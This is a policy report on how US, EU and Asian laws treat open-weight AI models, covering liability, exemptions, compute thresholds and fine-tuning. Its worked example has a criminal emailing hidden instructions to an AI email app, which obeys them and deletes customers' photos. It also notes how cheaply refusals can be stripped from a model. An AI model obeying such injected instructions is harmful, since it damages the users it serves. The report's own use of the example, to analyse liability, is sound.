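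The best case for the ARCH Act is that it puts pressure on developers before release, when they can still do something. Its findings describe frontier AI as a dangerous activity that reasonable care can't make safe and that a few companies conduct for profit. Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance that an open release will cause $10 billion of harm. Strict liability adds an expected cost of $100 million to the release. The developer then has a reason to test the model, filter its training data or publish a weaker version, and no official has to tell it which to choose. Victims also have someone to sue when the criminals who misused the model are abroad or have no money.

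Liability gives small developers less incentive to prevent a disaster, because they can't pay for all the damage. A startup with $300 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost from the same 1% risk is only $3 million. Requiring insurance would correct this, but the ARCH Act doesn't, and insurers might refuse to cover a risk that nobody can monitor or reduce once the weights are released.

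Open-source developers have an equally serious counterargument. A company that publishes free weights keeps only a small part of their value. Suppose the release in the example earns the developer $50 million and saves its users $500 million. The benefits far exceed the $100 million in expected harm, but the developer would lose money by publishing, so it would keep the model closed. A developer that hosts its model can charge users enough to cover the risk, and can still reduce that risk after release.

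The ARCH Act would therefore probably end open releases of the strongest models by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, at least if a large state passed it. Open release in general would continue, since most developers of popular open models seem to be below the threshold. Two changes would make the act fairer while keeping its purpose. Courts could reduce damages if the attacker could have done the same harm with existing tools, and the act could require insurance up to a fixed amount and cap liability at that amount. Victims of the worst disasters would get less, but a cautious developer could work out what publishing a model would cost.

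### Do the large labs want to suppress open competitors?

Opponents of these bills often accuse the leading closed labs of regulatory capture, saying the labs are asking for rules that would hurt competitors who give their models away. The labs do have a commercial motive to support such rules.

Their past conduct lends the charge some support. OpenAI openly called for the licensing of powerful models around the time of the first global AI Safety Summit, according to CSIS. In September 2026 Schiff wrote approvingly in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", and less than three months later he introduced a licensing bill. OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's July letter in defence of open weights only after their absence had become news. Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, argued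 that Anthropic claims to oppose a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good.

The bills themselves fit less well with the charge that closed labs want regulation to crush open competitors. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion, and most open-weight models fall below its compute threshold. A closed lab with that aim would have asked for a low threshold and a strict licence, but Anthropic's leaked draft did the opposite. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, attacked the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it put the company's business interests ahead of safety. If he is right, Anthropic was mainly trying to limit regulation of its own models.

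The strictest proposals for open models also come from groups that don't sell models. The Future of Life Institute wrote the ARCH Act. In the September letter to the Senate, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others said that AI companies "cannot be trusted" to set the rules for public safety. These groups may underestimate the value of open models to startups, but they would not gain customers if open models disappeared.

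A rule can help the large labs even if they never asked for it. Short reports and duties that grow with a company's spending give them little advantage over open competitors. A licence requirement helps them more, because they have the money to wait for approval and already have lobbyists and safety staff in Washington. Strict liability for published weights would help closed labs most, since they could keep selling access while open competitors decided publishing was too risky.

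## The European Union's AI Act: the open-source exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act has an explicit exemption for open-source models, unlike the three American state laws. This narrow exemption spares developers some documentation but doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

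The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. They bind a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and first offers it in the EU, wherever that company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a careful company will follow them.

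Under the guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At the $2-an-hour chip price used earlier for SB 1047, that much computing costs about $139,000, so the Act reaches many startups that no American frontier law covers. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside these rules, however much computing its training took. A site such as Hugging Face is not the provider of the models other people upload. When a group of organisations trains a model together, the group's coordinator is usually the provider.

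### What the exemption covers

The table combines the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main duties, with the guidelines.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
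| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The exemption rests on the idea that an open-source developer already provides the transparency that the documents are meant to ensure. But published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering those two subjects remain. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' refusals to let others mine their work for data.

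The exemption spares a developer less work than the table suggests. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and architecture, and explain what the model takes in and produces, what it can and can't do, and how to build it into a product. This covers much of what a downstream company would want to know. The developer does not have to document its training and testing process or its evaluation results. For a small company outside Europe, not needing a representative there may matter more.

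### Which licences qualify

A licence qualifies if it lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. It may require people to credit the developer and to keep the same terms if they redistribute the model. It doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or redistribution, requires a separate licence for some commercial uses, or adds conditions for companies with more than a set number of users.

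OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b passes this test. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, including commercially, and Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is about half the systemic-risk threshold.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 doesn't qualify for the exemption, because it requires large businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement. A two-person startup may use K3 without one, but under the guidelines the exemption depends on the licence's terms, not on who uses the model. This probably makes no difference for K3, which has probably crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations anyway. A startup that put the same clause on a smaller model would have to write the documentation, and appoint a representative if it was based outside the EU. It would have to decide whether the fees it hoped to collect from large hosting companies justified the extra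 work.

Safety clauses are harder to judge because one paragraph of the guidelines allows no limits on use beyond requirements to give credit and keep the same licence terms, while a later one allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate and must not unfairly target particular groups. A ban on making biological weapons would surely qualify, but a ban on all military use, like the one in Meta's Llama licence, might not, because it would also stop an army from using the model to translate letters. Developers may verify users' identities before a download for security reasons, but may not refuse them because of their country of origin.

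This test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's, which also requires information about the training data. Some of the sixteen releases that Mozilla examined could therefore count as open source under EU law even though none met the stricter definition.

### When charging money ends the exemption

A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. It includes requiring a support contract, or offering the model only on the developer's own website if users there must pay or look at advertisements. Collecting personal data as a condition of access also counts, unless the developer uses the data only for security and makes no money from it. A startup that requires an email address before a download and then uses it for marketing could lose the exemption.

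A startup that publishes its weights for free can also sell support, a premium version or a hosted service without losing the exemption, as long as nobody has to buy anything to use the model. Transactions between microenterprises never count as charging for the model.

The rules work less well for a staged release, in which a developer hosts a model for some weeks before publishing the weights. The guidelines count a model as placed on the market when it is first available through a programming interface. The weights are not public at that point, so the exemption seems not to apply, and a startup from outside the EU would need a representative before the launch. The startup could avoid this requirement by publishing the weights on the first day. That is the wrong incentive, because a hosted period is one of the few chances to find a hazard while the developer can still fix it. The Commission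 could solve this by extending the exemption to developers that commit to publishing the weights by a fixed date.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The case for the exemption is that publishing a model's weights makes it more transparent, but this doesn't justify an exemption from duties that address danger, because publication doesn't make the model safer. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

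The count includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer throws away. It leaves out evaluations and failed experiments. It also leaves out the training of a larger model whose outputs the developer uses for distillation, so a company could stay below the threshold by distilling a model far above it. New York's legislature wrote a clause against this in 2025 and later repealed it. In the EU, the safeguard is the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

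A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. At the SB 1047 prices, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, and that would fall to about $6 million after two more years of the price trend measured by Epoch AI. Because there is no revenue test, a startup with no revenue that spends this much has the same systemic-risk duties as Google. The founders' complaint about cost is therefore stronger against the EU's rules than it was against SB 1047, which had a $100 million minimum.

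The developer can contest the classification by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. This argument suits open-weight developers, whose models usually trail by several months. But they have to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and meet the duties while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe.

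The comparison is with the best models at the time, not with a fixed level of ability, so a developer that always stays half a year behind might win the argument every time. The White House's "state-of-the-art" test has the same problem.

### Watching over a model that other people run

Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), a copy of the legal text, lists the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it behave dangerously, and must assess and mitigate risks from its development, release and use. The guidelines require this throughout the model's life, although a provider that has published the weights can no longer monitor or change other people's copies.

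Neither the Act nor the guidelines explicitly require a provider to do the impossible. The guidelines call for effective, adequate and proportionate measures, and allow a mix of continuous work and more thorough reviews before important decisions, which surely include publishing the weights. A sensible provider would do most of its work before publication, using a worst-case test like OpenAI's and, where it helps, filtered training data. Afterwards it could follow research on attacks against its model, monitor its own hosted version for misuse, and repeat its tests when training methods improve, though what it learned would mostly help with its next model.

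The duty to report serious incidents is broader than in the American state laws. It covers harm that a model "directly or indirectly" leads to, so a provider that learned of a crippling attack on a hospital would probably have to report it, even if a criminal used a downloaded copy of the model to direct the attack. The state laws would probably not require that report. The cybersecurity duty, by contrast, matters most before the provider publishes the model.

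### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, chaired one of the working groups behind the safety chapter.

The Code follows the Act's division between open models with and without systemic risk. According to the introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency part did not apply to qualifying open-source models, the copyright part applied to every provider, and the safety part applied only to models with systemic risk. An open-source startup whose model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations therefore needs only to follow the copyright chapter and complete the Commission's separate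 template for summarizing training content. Above that threshold, the safety chapter applies to open-weight developers as it does to others.

Signing the Code has practical advantages for a small provider. The Commission will mainly check whether a signatory keeps to the Code, and may reduce its fine because of commitments it has carried out. A company that doesn't sign must explain its own method, for instance by comparing it with the Code point by point, and may get more requests for information and for access to its model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, but Meta has many lawyers. A ten-person company would find it harder to design and defend an alternative.

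The safety chapter is still demanding for a newcomer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. When the rules took effect, the Commission said in its guidelines that it would give particular consideration to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk, and would take into account that outside evaluators were still few and their methods inconsistent. These allowances help newcomers with timing but don't reduce their duties.

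### When fine-tuning makes a startup a provider

The Commission regards a startup that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the startup neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of a legal threshold, which is 10^25 operations if the original has systemic risk and 10^23 if not.

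| Original model | Operations used to train it | Modifier's threshold | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | $1.4 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $18 million |
| Unknown, no systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | $46,000 |
| Unknown, systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |

Suppose a startup fine-tunes Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on one billion tokens of customer-service records. The fine-tuning uses 1.9 × 10^20 operations by the rule of six, about 1/5,000 of the threshold. To become a provider, the startup would have to use over five trillion tokens, a third of what Moonshot used for K2's initial training. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that companies making small modifications "should not be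 unduly burdened", and the threshold achieves this for ordinary fine-tuning.

If Moonshot had not published K2's parameter and token counts, and the startup had no other way to estimate K2's training compute, the fallback figure would apply and the startup's threshold would be 30 times lower. Startups that plan heavy fine-tuning therefore have a reason to prefer models whose developers disclose these counts.

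A startup that modifies a model enough to become a provider under the Act has to document only its own changes and the data it added. It can also use the open-source exemption if it publishes its version on qualifying terms. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the startup takes on all the extra duties for such models.

Cursor, the maker of the coding assistant, may have crossed both thresholds. It reportedly used three times as much compute on its Composer models as went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, which is nine times the one-third limit. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from also counts toward the systemic-risk threshold. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, which would bring the total to about 2.3 × 10^25. On these rough figures, Cursor would be the provider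 of a model with presumed systemic risk, although K2.5 itself was below the threshold.

The one-third test is a poor guide to danger, because someone can strip out a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The guidelines describe the test as only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a modification that used little compute significantly changed a model's systemic risk and made the modifier a provider. That would put responsibility on the person who removed the safeguards, but it would leave startups less certain of their legal obligations.

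The original developer's position is also uncertain. The Commission reasons that a developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the one-third threshold will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, this covers modifications using up to 10^25 operations, far more training than any realistic safety test could imitate. A California committee acknowledged the same problem in SB 1047.

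A startup can become a provider without training a model. If an American developer publishes a model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU, a startup that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. The startup would have to document training it didn't carry out, and it couldn't use the open-source exemption, because a licence that forbids use in the EU isn't free and open-source. European startups should check for such clauses before they choose a model.

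### Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop its further supply. Recalling one means trying to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled after people already have it. Both definitions cover measures aimed at a result, which suggests that a provider of open weights would have to make a serious effort but would not have to succeed.

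In the hospital example, the Commission could ask the developer to restrict the model by taking down the weights while keeping a monitored hosted service. A withdrawal would end both the downloads and the hosted service. A recall might also require the developer to warn known users, publish a corrected version, and ask hosting sites and cloud companies to delete their copies. The request would go only to the developer, so other people could keep running their copies.

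The EU has accepted elsewhere that a developer can do less after an open release. From December 2, 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, if their makers haven't taken reasonable precautions. Under the regulation's preamble, providers should correct reported misuse as far as is reasonable given how they distribute the system, with open-source release as an example. Only providers that keep effective control are expected to report on misuse. Nothing extends this reasoning to the power to recall a general-purpose model, but that power could sensibly be read the same way.

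Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue in which the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the case. For an open-weight developer, the useful commitments would cover future releases, such as hosting its next model for two months before publishing the weights. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises guidance in which the AI Office said it had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expected these to intensify after August 2026, and would use its formal powers when they were not enough. This approach suits small providers but is riskier for open-weight models, because people can keep downloading them during the discussions.

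### What the Digital Omnibus changed for small companies

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, left the open-source exemption, the 10^25 presumption and the recall power unchanged. But it removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice binding on everyone, so the Code stays voluntary.

Most of its relief is for companies that make or use "high-risk" AI systems, for example in hiring or medical devices. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. ACT, a trade association for small developers, welcomed the changes in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) because its members had found the high-risk duties disproportionate. The law also extends simpler paperwork and other help to a new class of "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these companies have outgrown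 the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees, and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

A startup that provides a general-purpose model benefits little from this. Small mid-caps now face the lower of two maximum fines for most violations involving AI systems, but fines on model providers fall under a different article, which the Omnibus didn't amend. For a company with €2 million in annual turnover, the legal maximum is still €15 million, more than seven years' revenue. The Commission must consider the circumstances and is very unlikely to impose that much, but an investor reading the law will notice the figure.

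The AI Act's rule on supplier agreements may cause trouble for open-source developers. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the system's maker covering the information and technical help the maker needs. The exemption for free open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking the rule. Under a literal reading, a developer might owe an agreement to every medical startup that downloads its model, including startups it doesn't know about. A court might decide that merely publishing a model doesn't make someone a supplier under this rule. The Commission should settle the point before the high-risk rules apply.

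### Is the line in the right place?

The EU made concessions to open-source developers. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's community blog, lists full or partial exemptions for research models and open-source releases. Developers can still object that the systemic-risk duties assume control they don't have. This objection is weaker than it was against the early drafts of SB 1047, because the Act doesn't require anyone to be able to shut down every copy, and a developer can test, document and report even after it has lost control of the weights.

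The exemption applies only to models below the systemic-risk threshold. It lets developers skip documenting how they tested a model that nobody can recall, but closed developers below the threshold have no duty to assess catastrophic risk either. Above the threshold, open and closed models face the same rules, which is what MacCarthy wants from the American review programme. For catastrophic risk, the more serious worry is that the threshold is based on compute, which is a weak measure of ability. Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, may have fallen below the EU's threshold.

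The Commission can adjust the threshold and add benchmarks without new legislation. Lowering the threshold would cover efficient models that now fall below it, but it would also bring in startups that spend only a few million dollars on training. Adding a test for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, would be better. It would cover an efficient open-weight model that can break into a hospital's network, but not an equally large model that can't.

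## European product and cybersecurity law: how open-source software is exempted

Decades before anyone published model weights, open-source developers faced the problem of copies they couldn't control. Two EU laws adopted in October 2024 address it in similar ways, by exempting developers who don't supply their software commercially and placing most duties on the company that builds the software into a product.

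The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful. Neither has a compute threshold, so both can apply to a small model that no frontier law covers. Their open-source exemptions don't depend on how dangerous the software is, whereas the AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

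### When open-source software becomes commercial

The Cyber Resilience Act covers only products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A company can supply a free product commercially, so giving software away does not by itself exempt it. But under the preamble, free and open-source software counts as non-commercial unless the manufacturer monetises it.

| Signs of commercial activity | Not commercial in itself |
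|---|---|
| Charging a price | Publishing regular releases |
| Selling technical support for more than it costs | Selling support at cost |
| Using the software as a platform to make money from other services | Receiving money or code from companies that use the software |
| Requiring personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability | Earning money as a non-profit that spends all its surplus on non-profit aims |
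| Taking donations above costs in order to make a profit | Taking donations with no intention of making a profit |

People who contribute code to someone else's open-source project have no duties. Hosting software on an open repository does not count as supplying it commercially, so a site such as Hugging Face would not become a distributor just by storing other people's files.

The Product Liability Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation or research (preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial here too, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024).

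### What open-source organisations won

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, several free-software organisations warned of a "chilling effect" on open-source development, according to Wikipedia's article *Cyber Resilience Act*. Fermigier (2026), in a review for the French free-software site LinuxFr.org also titled *Cyber Resilience Act*, explains that the main dispute was over the meaning of "commercial activity". A project that sold a little support or accepted donations could reasonably worry that it would have the same duties as a software company.

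The final law exempts individual contributors and projects that nobody monetises. It also creates a new legal category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keep it viable, but are not its manufacturer. Many stewards will be foundations, but companies can be stewards too.

A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities when they ask. It must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in developing the software. It also has to report severe incidents, but only those affecting systems it provides for that development. Authorities can't fine a steward for any breach of the law.

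Many software companies sell one edition of a program and give away another, and the law is unclear about whether they can be stewards. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that manufactures anything. The French text has "other than the manufacturer", which excludes only the manufacturer of the software in question. The two versions are equally valid. Fermigier points out that the Commission's guidance of July 2026 goes further than either by letting one company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free one. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could disagree.

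### Reporting vulnerabilities since September 2026

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, and severe incidents affecting the products' security, to national cybersecurity teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Severe incidents include an attacker getting malicious code into a product.

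ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the reporting deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what happened and how they can protect themselves.

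According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), these duties also cover products that were on the market before the rest of the law applies. A startup that already sells an app with an open model inside therefore has to be ready to report now. Authorities can't fine companies in the EU's micro and small categories for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can fine them for other breaches. Fermigier adds that companies have to enter their reports by hand in about twenty fields, because the reporting platform opened without a programming interface.

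### What the manufacturer must do from December 2027

The main duties apply from December 11, 2027. A manufacturer must assess its product's security risks, design the product to limit them, document this work and put the CE mark on the product to show that it complies. It must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. It must correct, withdraw or recall a product that doesn't comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to CMS's *AI in every product*.

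The manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, including parts that volunteers wrote. It must check each component carefully, for example by looking at the component's update history, searching public vulnerability databases or running tests. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the component's maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and share any code it wrote for the fix. The volunteers don't have to act on this information.

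CMS applies the same rule to AI, so a company that builds an open model into a product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer. Checking the model matters because security researchers found around 100 models on one large repository that ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them. The site's scanners can miss such files, and even a clean file may contain a model that outsiders can easily hijack.

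Fine-tuning could bring a startup under the Cyber Resilience Act with far less training than it would take to become a provider under the AI Act. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the part affected. CMS considers fine-tuning a strong sign of substantial modification. The test is whether the change affects the product's security compliance or its intended purpose, so even a small amount of training could be enough.

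### Liability when the developer can still publish updates

The Product Liability Directive ties a manufacturer's liability to its control over the product. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through someone else.

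A company that hosts a model clearly has this ability. A company that commercially publishes a model's weights can't change anyone's copy, but it can upload a corrected version. The definition refers to supplying updates, not installing them, so on a literal reading the company keeps control for as long as it can publish fixes. The wording favours this reading, although the company could argue that control ends when someone downloads the weights.

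That reading is less harsh than it sounds, because once the developer had published an effective fix, a victim could hardly blame it for a missing update just because somebody kept running the old version. The rule requires only what the developer can still do, unlike a shutdown duty covering every copy.

Keeping control, however, prolongs the developer's obligations. A manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at release or while the product remained under its control. A developer that keeps control for years after publication therefore has to follow research on new attacks throughout that time. It would also have to pay for fixes to a model that may no longer earn it anything.

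The directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 (a correction in May changed the date from December 9). How this date applies to downloads is less clear. The draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats all copies of one version of a program as placed on the market when the maker first offers that version. The guidance doesn't apply to the directive, but if courts took the same view, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, would stay outside the new rules no matter when someone downloaded it. A product that a startup built on it and launched in 2027 would be covered.

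### One model, three distributors

Suppose that in 2028 a group of volunteers trains a small language model and publishes the weights, code and training data under a free licence. A foundation hosts the project, pays two maintainers and plans the releases, with regular funding from companies that use the model. A startup with 20 employees fine-tunes the model and sells it in an app that sorts people's email and files. A criminal then sends the app's customers an email with hidden instructions, and the app follows them and deletes the customers' family photographs.

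If the model counts as free and open-source software, the duties are as follows.

| | Volunteers | Foundation | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role under the Cyber Resilience Act | None | Steward | Manufacturer |
| Before release | Nothing | Have a cybersecurity policy | Assess risks, check the model, document the product, add the CE mark |
| After the attack | May report it voluntarily | Report the flaw if it lies in the model that the foundation helps develop | Report within 24 hours, warn customers, fix the app, tell the maintainers |
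| Possible fines | None | None | Yes, but not for missing the 24-hour deadline |
| Compensation under the directive | None | None, if its activity is non-commercial | Liable to customers if the app was defective |

The customers can claim for their photographs because the directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. A law firm that lost its case files would have no claim under the directive. Customers have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the loss. If either point is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, a court must presume it, as long as the customers show that it is likely. The startup could still rebut the presumption.

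Neither the criminal's involvement nor a disclaimer in the app's terms or the model's licence reduces what the startup owes. The startup also can't recover the money from the volunteers or the foundation under the directive, because they aren't liable. If it had used a commercial developer's model, that developer could be liable too, and the startup could seek a contribution from it. A small developer can protect itself by getting the startup to waive this right in a contract.

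There is a good case for making the startup responsible. It chose the model, gave it access to people's files and earned money from the product, and it can send an update to every customer. The volunteers may not know the app exists. The ARCH Act, the American model bill, would instead put liability on the original frontier developer.

However, the European approach shifts the burden from open-source developers to startups. Nobody can find a hidden weakness by reading a model's weights the way a programmer can read a component's source code, so the startup may be liable for a flaw it had little chance of finding. If it goes bankrupt, its customers may get nothing, although EU countries can set up compensation schemes for such cases. The law also doesn't settle who pays the maintainers, which Fermigier lists as unfinished work. A startup that depends on a free model would be wise to contribute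 to its upkeep.

### Are model weights software?

Legislators wrote these laws with ordinary programs in mind, and model weights don't fit their definitions well. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as consisting of "computer code". BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* interprets this broadly to include any code that instructs a computer. The European Commission's draft guidance described computer code more narrowly, as either machine code that a processor executes or source code in a programming language. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that another program reads. A release that includes a program to run the model is easier to classify as software.

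If weights alone are not software, a company could publish them commercially without any duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. The startup's app would still be covered, because the app is software even if the weights inside it are not.

Even if weights are software, they may not be *open-source* software, which must have openly shared source code. A model's source code is arguably the training code and data used to produce it, in which case most open-weight models would not qualify. But people who want to change a model usually start from its weights, so the weights arguably serve as its source code.

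Volunteers face little risk whether or not a model counts as open-source software, because both laws apply only to commercial supply. The question matters more to a company that gives a model away without making money from it. If the model is open-source software, the company is outside the Cyber Resilience Act. If it is not, the authorities could treat the free release as part of the company's business and impose all the duties of a manufacturer on the company. In that case, a foundation that supported the model could not be a steward. The Commission should settle this question before December 2027. Its draft guidance mentioned the overlap with the AI Act as a possible subject for later advice.

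It is similarly unclear whether model weights count as a product under the Product Liability Directive. According to its preamble, as reproduced by Lexaris, providers of AI systems are manufacturers, but information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that a file of weights is only information, and a victim could answer that weights, unlike an e-book, determine what a machine does. The startup can't rely on the developer's argument, because the directive defines a component as any item built into a product, "whether tangible or intangible".

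### Misuse without an integrator

The European approach works best when open-source software reaches the people at risk through a company's product. In this report's hospital example, a criminal downloads a model and uses it to attack a hospital's network. No company has built the model into a product, so there is no integrator to hold responsible.

The duty to report vulnerabilities wouldn't apply to the model's developer either. The criminal runs the model on a computer of his own, so he isn't exploiting a flaw in the model without the system owner's permission. The company that made the hospital's network software would have to report the flaw he used to get in, which could help other hospitals protect themselves. If he had instead hijacked an AI assistant that the hospital had bought, the assistant's manufacturer would normally have to report that too. (Medical devices fall under separate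 rules.)

Injured patients might have a claim against a commercial developer under the Product Liability Directive. They would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect a published model to resist such misuse. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, because people can easily remove safeguards. The patients would have no claim under the directive against a non-commercial developer, however dangerous its model was.

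Exempting non-commercial authors makes sense for ordinary software flaws, because the company that sells the finished product can usually fix them. It makes less sense for catastrophic misuse, because a model is no safer when a charity publishes it. The Cyber Resilience Act's duties for stewards would be a better starting point for a non-profit that publishes a very capable model. The non-profit could keep a security policy, warn people about newly discovered dangers and cooperate with the authorities without controlling anyone's copy. But its duties would also need to include testing before release, which the Act doesn't require of stewards.

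## China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

None of these four countries requires a developer to be able to shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. South Korea is the only one that sets safety duties for models above a compute threshold. China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, has come closest to controlling open release. Since October 2026 its companies have had to register with the government before they export certain AI technologies, including the most capable models.

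| | Law on frontier developers | Open models | Small developers | Duty to stop released copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rules for public services; registration before listed exports | Draft offers automatic export licences | No general exemption | No |
| South Korea | Safety duties from 10^26 operations | Act is silent | Priority for state support, but no exemption | No |
| Japan | Duty to cooperate with government policy, without penalties | Act is silent | Few duties for anyone | No |
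| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | No rule | No frontier duties for anyone | No |

### China's rules for public services

China has no general AI law. Its main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* describes them as the country's first specific regulation of such services. They cover companies that use AI to generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. These companies must train on lawfully obtained data and keep prohibited content, including political content, out of the output. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

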